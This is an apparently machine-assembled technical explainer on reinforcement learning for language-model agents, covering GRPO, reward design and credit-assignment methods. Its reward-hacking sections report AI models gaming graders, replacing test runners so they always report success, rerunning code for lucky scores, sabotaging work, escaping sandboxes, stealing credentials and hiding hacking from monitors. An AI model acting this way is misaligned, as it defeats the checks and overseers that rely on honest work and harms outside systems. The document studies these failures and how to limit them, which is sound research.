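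When a preference score is added to the task reward, GRPO can give small differences in that score a large influence on training. Suppose the reward is 1 for success plus 0.1 times a preference score, and four attempts all succeed with preference scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.49. The shared reward for success cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight of 0.1, so the advantages are −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34. These are as large as the advantages in a group where some attempts fail, although the differences in preference score may be noise. As the agent gets better at the task, all attempts succeed in more groups, and the preference model has more influence on training. Without the division by the standard deviation, the largest advantage in this group would be 0.0015.

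## Building the environment and the reward

In environment RL, a developer has to write both the setting in which the agent acts and the program that scores its attempts. Bugs in this code matter more than in ordinary software, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward, including behavior that exploits a bug.

### Setting up a task

The agent should be able to solve each task some of the time. Verma first tried RL on a task far beyond the base model, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 training steps. To prevent this, the developer can have the agent attempt each task several times before training and keep the tasks it solves in some attempts but not all. Huang and colleagues dropped software bugs that their agent fixed in all five trials. Verma also advises deciding before the run when to abandon it, for example if the first steps earn no reward.

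Every attempt at a task must start from the same state, because GRPO compares the attempts with each other. For the data-science agent, a reset means a new Python process and a clean copy of the table. Branching from the middle of an attempt is harder, since each branch needs its own copy of the environment. Huang and colleagues judged that doing this at every turn would take too many resources.

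The developer also has to isolate the agent from the outside world and from the code that computes its reward. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The same error could occur in a training environment.

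Next, a parser has to turn the model's text into something executable. If only a few actions are possible, the harness can compute the model's probability for each and choose only among them, which rules out invalid actions. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind for household tasks with about ten possible actions per state. This method cannot work for free-form code, so there the prompt usually prescribes a format. In *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning and then names a tool and its parameters in labelled fields. A program extracts the call, runs it and adds the result to the history.

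When the agent takes an invalid action, the environment can end the attempt, return an error message, subtract reward, or combine these. The data-science environment gives a reward of −1 and returns the error, so the agent can practise fixing it. A parser that silently corrects bad commands keeps more attempts from failing, but the agent then has no reason to learn the format.

The success check should measure the goal and depend little on chance. In the data-science environment, Wen, Wan and colleagues split each table at random into halves for training and testing, repeated this five times, and averaged the ROC AUC. With a single split, a mediocre classifier would sometimes get a high reward because the test half was easy.

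Finally, the agent needs enough turns and tokens to finish the task. Huang and colleagues allowed 20 turns when collecting training data, to save computation, and 50 in the final test. In Verma's first run on a number puzzle, every attempt hit the token limit before reaching an answer, so the reward stayed flat, which looked like a fault in the algorithm.

### How much a group of attempts can teach

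Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a share $m$ of the attempts in a group succeed. The group's mean is $m$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so the GRPO advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly. When two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. When only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero.

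If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts has mixed results with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The table applies this to groups of eight.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with any signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 98% | 15% | 54 |

A task at 2% therefore costs nearly seven times as many attempts per useful group as a task at 50%. Larger groups help only partly. With 64 attempts, 73% of groups at a 2% success rate carry a signal, but each group costs eight times as much. The best tasks also change during training, because a task that the agent solves half the time may soon become one that it almost always solves. (Some trainers keep filtering tasks by the variance of their rewards as training goes on.)

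A model can still learn when many groups give no training signal. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was improving on the remaining steps.

### Partial credit in the data-science reward

Partial credit produces a training signal even when no attempt fully succeeds. Suppose the data-science agent passed only if its classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.85. Eight attempts scoring between 0.60 and 0.80 would all fail and provide no training signal. If the reward is the ROC AUC itself, GRPO can favour the better programs.

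The penalty of −1 for a crash also affects what the agent learns first. Suppose that six of eight single-action attempts crash and the other two score 0.70 and 0.80. The mean reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.76. Each crash gets an advantage of −0.58, and the two working programs get +1.67 and +1.80, so nearly all of what the agent learns is to write code that runs. If a crash scored 0, the gap between the two working programs' advantages would grow from 0.13 to 0.31, and the agent would learn more about quality at this stage.

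Once the agent's code always runs, the same difference of 0.10 accounts for the whole update. If four attempts score 0.70 and four score 0.80, their advantages are −1 and +1. This is useful if the higher-scoring attempts really have better classifiers, but if the difference comes from the random splits, GRPO amplifies noise. This is another reason to average over several splits.

### What other rewards teach

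The numbers in the second column are invented for illustration.

| Reward | Example for the data-science agent | What it teaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 1 if ROC AUC reaches 0.85, otherwise 0 | Anything that leads to a pass | No signal when all attempts agree; wasted steps cost nothing |
| Partial credit | The ROC AUC of working code | Progress towards the goal | The agent may settle for the easy part |
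| Format reward | 0.1 for code the parser can read | Usable commands | Pays for well-formed wrong answers |
| Step penalty | −0.02 per action | Short attempts | Discourages checking and exploring |
| Rubric judge | A model's rating of how the agent debugged | Good working habits | The agent can learn to exploit the judge's errors |

Tool calls allow finer partial credit than most tasks. *MATCH* (2026) distinguishes systems that score a whole call as right or wrong from systems that score its parts. Qian and colleagues give 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 for correctness, based on the tool's name, the parameter names and their values. Suppose the right action is one call to a weather tool with a city and a date, and the agent gets only the date wrong. It earns three of the four matching points, so its correctness score is $6 \times \tfrac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$. With the format point,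 the total is 2.5 out of 4.

With this reward, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a tool-use benchmark from 42.0% to 58.4%, while SFT on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.5%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods tied at 44%. The comparison shows that RL with this reward can work well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. The reward also requires a known correct call at every step, which few long tasks have.

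Rewarding something that merely accompanies good work can make a model worse. When Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, the smallest model's benchmark score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was suitable fell from 56% to 5%.

Step penalties have a similar danger. When every attempt in a group succeeds, even a tiny penalty determines GRPO's whole update, as a small preference score does. The agent may then drop checks it needs on harder tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, suspect that a slight length penalty is one reason their agents explored unfamiliar environments so little.

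A rubric judge is a language model that scores behaviour against written criteria. Huang and colleagues wanted to discourage habits that passing tests cannot reveal, such as repeating a tool call or opening files that don't exist, and to encourage useful steps, such as writing a short script that reproduces the bug, even in attempts that might fail. Their judge weighted four criteria equally: following a prescribed workflow, gaining information, planning from earlier evidence, and avoiding errors. They also gave the judge the correct repair.

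The judge chose among possible next actions or among multi-turn continuations. A weak judge may do better with continuations, because differences between single actions are often too small for it to detect. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent only on attempts that also passed the tests, which gave higher test accuracy than selecting by tests alone. Because the judge filtered data for SFT, the experiment doesn't show how well the same rubric would work as a reward in RL, where the agent could adapt to the judge's mistakes.

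### A search agent that learned to look careful

Verma documents a clear case of reward hacking, or earning reward in unintended ways, in an agent that answers questions by searching. The main reward was F1, a measure between 0 and 1 of how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct answer. Verma added a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. If $B$ is the sum of these extra terms, the reward was

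$$R = F_1 + B$$

At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. The agent's answers looked well supported, and it searched only about once per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as attempts ran into the length limit, and collapsed again at step 1,416 even after the limit was doubled.

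The GRPO calculation helps explain the failure. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, $F_1$ is zero for each, and any differences in reward come from $B$. The whole update then trains the agent to improve its score on $B$ rather than to answer correctly.

Verma's repair was to make the extra terms depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. The multiplier, or gate, is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1 = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. With $B = 0.4$, a wrong answer now earns 0 instead of 0.4, and a perfect one earns 1.29 instead of 1.4. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking.

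The gate's drawback is that groups in which every answer is wrong once again provide no training signal. On very hard tasks, Verma recommends SFT, partial credit or easier questions first. The gate also cancels the penalties for wrong answers, so an agent that fails after fifty useless searches gets the same reward as one that fails immediately.

Removing all the extra terms did not work either. With F1 alone, the agent made too many tool calls, training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Training lasted longer with the ungated reward, but the agent performed worse than with the gated one. It is unclear which term prevents the excessive calls, because Verma paused the run without the tool-call penalty at about step 250.

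### Reward hacking at AI laboratories

Stronger models find subtler weaknesses. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that reran unchanged code until it got a lucky timing result. The model's notes included the phrase "same code, lucky measurement". Any environment that keeps the best of many noisy scores can be exploited this way. The data-science environment is less vulnerable because it averages its scores and ends the attempt when the code first runs.

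OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. This reasoning is not cheating in itself, but a model that acts on it may depart from the task when it believes the grader would reward something else.

A reward function can also receive information it shouldn't. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a bug that exposed models' written reasoning to the reward function in 8% of Anthropic's environments. This could teach a model to make its reasoning look good instead of showing how it reached its answer. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 is faulty is about 0.02%.

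A second checker that doesn't affect the reward can reveal cheating that the reward checker misses. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test collection with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker. A program that passes an exploitable checker but fails the secure one has probably exploited a flaw.

### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model that learns to exploit a test suite might also start to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported this in models trained on real coding environments. The models first learned about hacks from prompts or synthetic documents. After learning to use these hacks in RL, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

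Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming-contest problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before any test ran. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes. The table shows misbehaviour rates (%) for Olmo models that learned to hack without a KL penalty.

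| Model | Source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 27 |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7 | 15 |

The effect was uneven. In the worst run, 10.8 of the 12.8 points came from the test about framing a colleague. That run's comparison model, which had the same training with the loopholes closed, had also become slightly more likely to misbehave. The documents may also have contributed, since they raised misbehaviour in two of the four models before any RL. Hu, Wright and colleagues had already found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents which only discuss hacking can increase or decrease it.

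With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often included statements that it was solving the problem properly. It also misbehaved less in the other tests. Keeping a policy close to its reference model therefore doesn't prevent hacking, and may make it harder for a monitor to detect.

Yudelson and Ivanov removed both the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied, hackable coding environments and let the models discover the flaws themselves. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. After training, both models hacked more often in new environments, but their scores on Anthropic's six misbehaviour tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov caution that nearly all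 their environments involved software and that their training may have been too weak to produce a wider change.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also found no misbehaviour on its main test in versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to hack. But in the GPT-4o version, an internal feature that the study associates with toxic personas became more active.

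The most severe results come from a larger experiment at Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and they found no signs of self-preservation or research sabotage.

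This pattern partly agrees with the one Yudelson and Ivanov found, because in both cases the misbehaviour appeared mainly where there was a score to gain. The extent of the misbehaviour differed greatly between the experiments. Model size, the amount of RL and the realism of the environments could each explain the difference, but no experiment has varied them separately.

### Limiting the damage

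Anthropic's 2025 study found that preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked. Inoculation prompting means explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, for instance by telling the model to hard-code the expected test results. This probably works because the model learns to cheat when asked rather than in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation prompting reduced the learning of bad behaviour in four SFT settings without much loss of useful skills.

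If that explanation is right, forbidding hacks during training while still rewarding them should make models misbehave more widely. Yudelson and Ivanov tried this with strongly worded prompts. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, but the models did not start to misbehave more widely.

Developers can also monitor training attempts, though an agent may learn to evade a monitor that affects its reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while staff built a classifier designed to avoid this incentive. Some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand. Checking the finished model is not enough, because Qi and colleagues found their model's misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

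## Assigning credit to tokens, actions and turns

A reward function scores an action or a whole attempt, but training changes the probabilities of single tokens. The data-science agent's second program repeats its first attempt except for the few tokens of `probability=True`, and those tokens are why it earns 0.70. Credit assignment turns one reward into an advantage for each token.

### Choosing from a list of actions

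Early methods for language-model agents avoided the problem by treating each action as one unit. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) gave a model six commands for acting in a simulated room, such as "turn left" and "pick up". Their method, GLAM, computes the probability that the model would write each command, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and samples a command from them, so the model never writes freely. PPO then trains the model on the environment's rewards.

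The model, Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, succeeded on 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps. The same network with only its word embeddings pretrained was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. On a simple navigation task, GLAM reached 82%, while a model trained to imitate a perfect scripted player reached 73%. But when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", average success across their tasks fell to 12%. RL had tied the agent's skill to particular command names, much as SFT did in the Sokoban experiments of Lin and colleagues.

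The product of token probabilities also favours short actions, because every extra token multiplies the result by a number below one. GLAM's commands were all short, so this mattered little. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, met the problem in a simulated kitchen, where actions had different lengths. Their method, TWOSOME, divides each action's log-probability by its length:

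$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\log P(a \mid s) / L(a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\log P(a' \mid s) / L(a')\right)}$$

$P(a \mid s)$ is the product of the token probabilities, and the sum runs over the valid actions. Setting $L(a) = 1$ for every action gives GLAM's rule.

Suppose the model gives each word of "serve the dish" a probability of 0.50 and each word of "pick up the tomato" 0.55. The products are 0.125 and 0.092, so GLAM's rule would choose to serve the dish 58% of the time, even though each word of the other phrase is more probable. Dividing each phrase's log-probability by its number of words means comparing 0.50 with 0.55 instead, and the agent would pick up the tomato 52% of the time.

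An action's length can count tokens or words, and words work better. The model's tokeniser splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The model might give "ch" a probability of 0.10, but after "ch", "op" is nearly certain, at 0.95. Counting tokens gives the action a score of $\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.95} = 0.31$, while counting words gives 0.095. The first score is three times as high only because the tokeniser split the word.

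Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested TWOSOME with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, and two in VirtualHome, a simulated house. When TWOSOME corrected for action length by word count, it learned the best policy on all four tasks. Without any length correction, the agent learned quickly at first, then suddenly got worse on three of them. The method is slow because the model has to score every valid action at every step. Tan and colleagues add that training a small conventional RL agent from scratch is far faster and uses far less computation, although that agent learned a worse policy on most of these tasks.

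Neither method can handle free-form text, because the model can write an action and compute its probability but has no complete list of actions to rescale the probabilities over.

Long actions also make whole-action credit noisy. If a program scores well, training reinforces its choice of classifier, its variable names and its comments equally. The effects on irrelevant tokens eventually cancel out, but this may take a great many attempts.

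### What happens when every token is a time step

A simple way to assign credit to tokens is to treat each one as a separate action and train a critic to predict the return after it. The environment gives a reward only when the agent's full action is complete, so every token except the last has a reward of zero. Wen, Wan and colleagues show that if the discount factor is below 1, this simple version solves a different problem from the original one.

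Consider an action of $n$ tokens, $w^1, \dots, w^n$. Let $\gamma_w$ be the discount between tokens inside an action and $\gamma_a$ the discount between actions. In the naive version the two are equal. Under the best policy, the value of having written the first $j$ tokens is the discounted value of writing one more:

$$Q(s, w^{1:j}) = \gamma_w \max_{w^{j+1}} Q(s, w^{1:j+1})$$

Applying this rule repeatedly until the last token gives

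$$Q(s, w^{1:j}) = \gamma_w^{\,n-j}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma_a \max_{w'} Q(s', w')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $w'$ the first token of the next action. The correct value has no factor in front of the bracket. The first token's value is therefore too small by a factor of $\gamma_w^{\,n-1}$. At a discount of 0.95, that leaves 0.70 of the value for an action of 8 tokens, 0.20 for 32 tokens and 0.0015 for 128.

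Suppose the data-science agent chooses its classifier near the start of a 128-token program, and the better choice raises the ROC AUC by 0.10. At the first token, this changes the value the critic has to predict by only 0.00015, which is too small to detect among its prediction errors. For a choice at the last token, the difference is the full 0.10. Training then concentrates on the end of the program, although the important decision came at the beginning.

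The discount can also make the agent prefer a program with a lower score. Suppose the agent can close a bracket and score 0.70, or first write five more tokens that set a useful option and score 0.75. At the point of choice, the longer program is worth $0.95^5 \times 0.75 = 0.58$, compared with 0.70 for the shorter one, so the agent learns to leave the option out.

Discounting at every token shrinks the reward further when an attempt has several actions. Suppose an attempt has three actions of 20 tokens each, the discount factor is 0.95, and the only reward comes at the end. The first token is 59 steps from the reward and receives 5% of it. With discounting only between actions, it would receive $0.95^2$, or 90%.

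### Removing the discount inside an action

The repair is called Bellman backup with action decomposition (BAD). A Bellman backup updates the estimated value of a state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. BAD discounts only when the environment responds:

$$V(s_t, w_t^{1:j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(s_t, w_t^{1:j+1}) & \text{if } j < n \\ R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } j = n \end{cases}$$

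If we repeat the earlier expansion with this rule, no factor remains in front of the bracket, so the best choice of tokens is also the best choice of action, however long the action is.

To apply the rule to the VirtualHome action "walk to kitchen", suppose each word is one token and the agent is looking for a pancake. It always begins with "walk to", then picks the kitchen, the bedroom or the bathroom with equal probability. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 0.90 for the kitchen and 0.30 for each of the other rooms.

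The value after "walk to" is the average of the three, 0.50. BAD copies it back without discounting, so the value before the action and the value after "walk" are also 0.50. Each token's credit is the change in value it causes.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Credit with BAD | Credit for the whole action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.40 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.40 |
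| kitchen | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

If the agent had written "bedroom", BAD would have given that token −0.20 and given "walk" and "to" zero. Whole-action credit would have given all three tokens −0.20. Because the agent picks a wrong room twice as often as the kitchen, the credit for "walk" and "to" averages to zero under whole-action credit too, but with more noise than under BAD.

This advantage depends on an accurate critic. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.55 after "walk", that token gets an undeserved credit of +0.05, and "to" gets −0.05. BAD needs an accurate prediction for every token, while a critic for whole actions needs only one per turn.

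Wen and colleagues combined BAD with PPO and called the result POAD, for policy optimisation with action decomposition. A critic learns the value after every token, GAE turns its predictions into advantages, and PPO clips the probability ratio of each token separately. (ETPO applies a similar decomposition to entropy-regularised training.)

They also argue that decomposition makes the search manageable, because 128 choices among 32,016 tokens amount to about four million options instead of the roughly $10^{577}$ possible texts of that length. But each choice depends on all the tokens before it, and decomposition doesn't reduce the number of possible beginnings. The method works only if the policy and the critic generalize from one beginning to similar ones.

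### How well POAD works

In Overcooked and VirtualHome, each action was 5 to 10 tokens long. POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and reached the same final performance or better, with less variation between the three runs. It also did better than the naive token-level method.

POAD differs from TWOSOME in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. After a search over settings, Wen and colleagues trained POAD for five passes over each batch of data and TWOSOME for one, which could explain part of POAD's speed. The naive method also used five passes, so comparing POAD with it comes closer to isolating the effect of the discount.

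As the formula predicts, POAD's lead over the naive method was consistently larger on the data-science tasks, where an action could be up to 128 tokens long. On the pharyngitis dataset, POAD's best program scored 0.728, compared with 0.708 for CAAFE, a system in which GPT-4 helps a human expert. However, POAD's program was the best from a run of 10,000 steps and was chosen using the same score reported here, so its result probably includes some luck.

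Wen and colleagues then took agents trained to heat a pancake in VirtualHome and gave them related tasks. The table shows average returns.

| New task | Untrained model | TWOSOME | Naive token level | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.135 | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| Hamburger | 0.134 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 0.760 |
| Apple pie | 0.166 | 0.730 | 0.714 | 0.765 |
| Pizza | 0.141 | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.763 |
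| Washing a plate | 0.053 | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| Laundry | 0.034 | 0.604 | 0.569 | 0.701 |

POAD leads on five of the six tasks in the table, although the paper's text gives seven out of eight. All three trained agents completed every task within 50 steps, so the returns measure only how quickly they finished. The improvements are small. With the training discount of 0.95, the gap between 0.712 and 0.755 on the cheese task is roughly one action, and on the laundry task POAD saved about three actions compared with TWOSOME.

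The tests of the discount itself are more informative. Wen and colleagues held the discount between actions at 0.95 and lowered the discount within actions from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The naive method fell further behind POAD with each reduction.

Setting every discount to 1 would also remove the distortion, but POAD and TWOSOME both did much worse without a discount between actions. This is probably because VirtualHome gives a reward of 1 for finishing, whether the agent takes 8 actions or 50, so an agent with no discount gains nothing by finishing sooner. Trainers who already set every discount to 1, as Shen and colleagues do, don't have the problem that BAD solves.

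All of these experiments used seven-billion-parameter models with short actions, and trained small added matrices instead of the full weights. If an agent writes a long passage of reasoning before each command, its critic must stay accurate over thousands of tokens, which is much harder.

### Why long attempts need credit for each turn

Current agents also take many more turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts typical attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, if one bad tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, training can also make 60 sensible turns less likely.

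The cleanest way to measure a turn's contribution is to restore the environment to its state before that turn, try a different action, continue with the same policy, and compare the average rewards. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate if the restoration is exact and everything else stays the same. Feeding the earlier text back to the model doesn't restore files, web sessions or other hidden parts of the environment, so it is not enough.

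Branching at every turn usually requires too many resources, as Huang and colleagues found with software tasks, so most methods estimate each turn's contribution from existing attempts. Zhang shows how this can fail with an example in which a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded attempt earns a reward of 1. The records would be the same whether the other action would have done better or worse. Without restoring the state to try the other action, or making further assumptions, nobody can tell whether the agent's choice deserves positive or negative credit.

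### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that attempts at the same task often pass through the same states, such as one page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the group's attempts took from each such state and compares what followed. It adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage:

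$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\, A^S(a_t^{(i)})$$

$A^E$ compares attempt $i$ with the other attempts in its group, as in GRPO. $A^S$ compares the discounted return after action $a_t^{(i)}$ with the average return over all actions taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

The paper illustrates the method with a shopping website. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item in the search results, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page of results and never finds the product. The first results page appears three times across the two attempts, and the agent takes a different action each time.

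With a discount of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the return is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ after the wrong item, 0.95 after the right one and 0 after the next page. These returns average 0.60. Subtracting this average, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives the three actions step advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

The wrong click gets less credit than the correct one, as it should, but its credit is still positive because the agent recovered from the mistake. The difference in credit comes only from the discount. A discount of 0.99 would reduce that difference from 0.09 to 0.02.

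The method adds very little computation. In one measurement, finding matching states and comparing the returns took 0.54 seconds of a training step of about 363 seconds. Removing either part of the advantage lowered performance.

GiGPO needs states that repeat, and whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state includes the whole history, as Huang and colleagues define it, two attempts no longer match once their actions differ. GiGPO matches only the environment's current state, so it treats two agents viewing the same page as being in the same state, even if one has already read a page that the other hasn't.

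In the household environment ALFWorld, more than 65% of distinct states appeared at least twice within a group. A software agent that edits files differently in each attempt would probably repeat far fewer states. When no states repeat, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes a later method, GraphGPO, which joins a group's attempts into one graph of states and scores each action by how much it shortens the path to success.

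### Judging actions with knowledge of the outcome

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from an idea that predates language-model agents. Once an attempt has succeeded, one can ask how much more likely each action looks to someone who knows about the success:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $h$ is the probability of the action given the state and the eventual success. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of $h$ to the policy's probability of the action equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If an action raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the attempt's return by this ratio gives more credit to actions that helped.

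Earlier hindsight methods trained a second model to estimate $h$. HCAPO instead puts the successful outcome in the language model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action's tokens. The model generates no new text in this step, which took 8.3% of training time.

HCAPO estimates the denominator by averaging the hindsight scores of all actions in the same attempt. It divides each action's score by this average, then limits the result to a fixed range. Three actions with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

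The original ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, whereas this shortcut compares it with the probabilities of other actions in other states. A routine command such as "go back" may be easy to predict with or without knowing the outcome, and it would then get a high ratio without having contributed anything.

HCAPO adds the hindsight term to GRPO's advantage, which raised success in ALFWorld from 77.6% to 91.4% with a seven-billion-parameter model. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan, Yang and colleagues note that small models may judge past actions less precisely.

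With a pass-or-fail reward, neither GiGPO nor HCAPO can give credit for useful work in a failed attempt. HCAPO multiplies the return by a hindsight ratio, but a failed attempt's return is zero, so the result is zero whatever the ratio. GiGPO scores a good search followed by a wrong answer lower than any action that led to success from the same state.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

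A search agent may find the right document and still answer incorrectly. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for finding the document by checking whether each tool call makes the correct answer, which the agent is never shown, easier to predict. After every call, a frozen copy of the original model computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given the attempt so far.

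Let $d_k$ be the negative of that average after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. It shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes easier to predict. The value of the state and the credit for the next call are

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose $d$ starts at 5.0. A search lists some promising pages and lowers it to 4.0, opening one of them lowers it to 0.5, and a second search finds nothing new. If we ignore the small constant, the credits for the three actions are 0.22, 2.08 and 0.

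The logarithm matters because a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the remaining uncertainty, while a drop from 5.1 to 5.0 reduces it by only about 2%. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls. This total depends only on the values at the start and end of the attempt, so an agent cannot raise it by adding useless searches.

The first search in this example gets little credit, although the agent could not have opened the page without it. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with those of the next few calls. With a window of two calls and a discount of 0.9, the search gets $(0.22 + 0.9 \times 2.08)/1.9 = 1.10$. After averaging, the total credit no longer depends only on the start and end. TRACE then adds the usual GRPO advantage, so a correct final answer still counts.

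On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4% to 42.6%. The baseline models had no RL training, so these gains include what the agents learned from outcomes as well as from turn-level credit. Tao and colleagues also report that their agents started to improve earlier in training.

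TRACE needs a single known answer in words, so it suits factual questions but not software repair, where many different programs can be correct. The frozen model's input also includes the agent's own writing, so an agent could earn credit for a list of guesses that happens to contain the answer, before it has found any evidence.

### Using a critic for each turn

A critic can estimate the value of a turn without repeated states or a known answer. ArCHer trains a critic to learn the value of whole turns and uses these values in a separate update to train the tokens within each turn. Zhang credits it with pioneering hierarchical training of multi-turn agents in 2024. Feng and colleagues object to the extra networks and computation that this approach requires.

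*SAPO* (single-rollout autoregressive policy optimisation; Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate critic by having the agent's own model predict the value. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the agent can never write. The difference between the model's raw scores for these entries is its value estimate. This difference estimates $V(s)$ when read before an action and $Q(s,a)$ when read after it.

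SAPO applies GAE from one turn to the next, using the value estimates read before each action, and gives every token in a turn the same advantage. It therefore has no discount inside an action, as in BAD, but it doesn't try to find out which tokens mattered. It still computes and clips the probability ratio for each token. (Whether the ratio should cover a whole sequence instead is a question about stability.)

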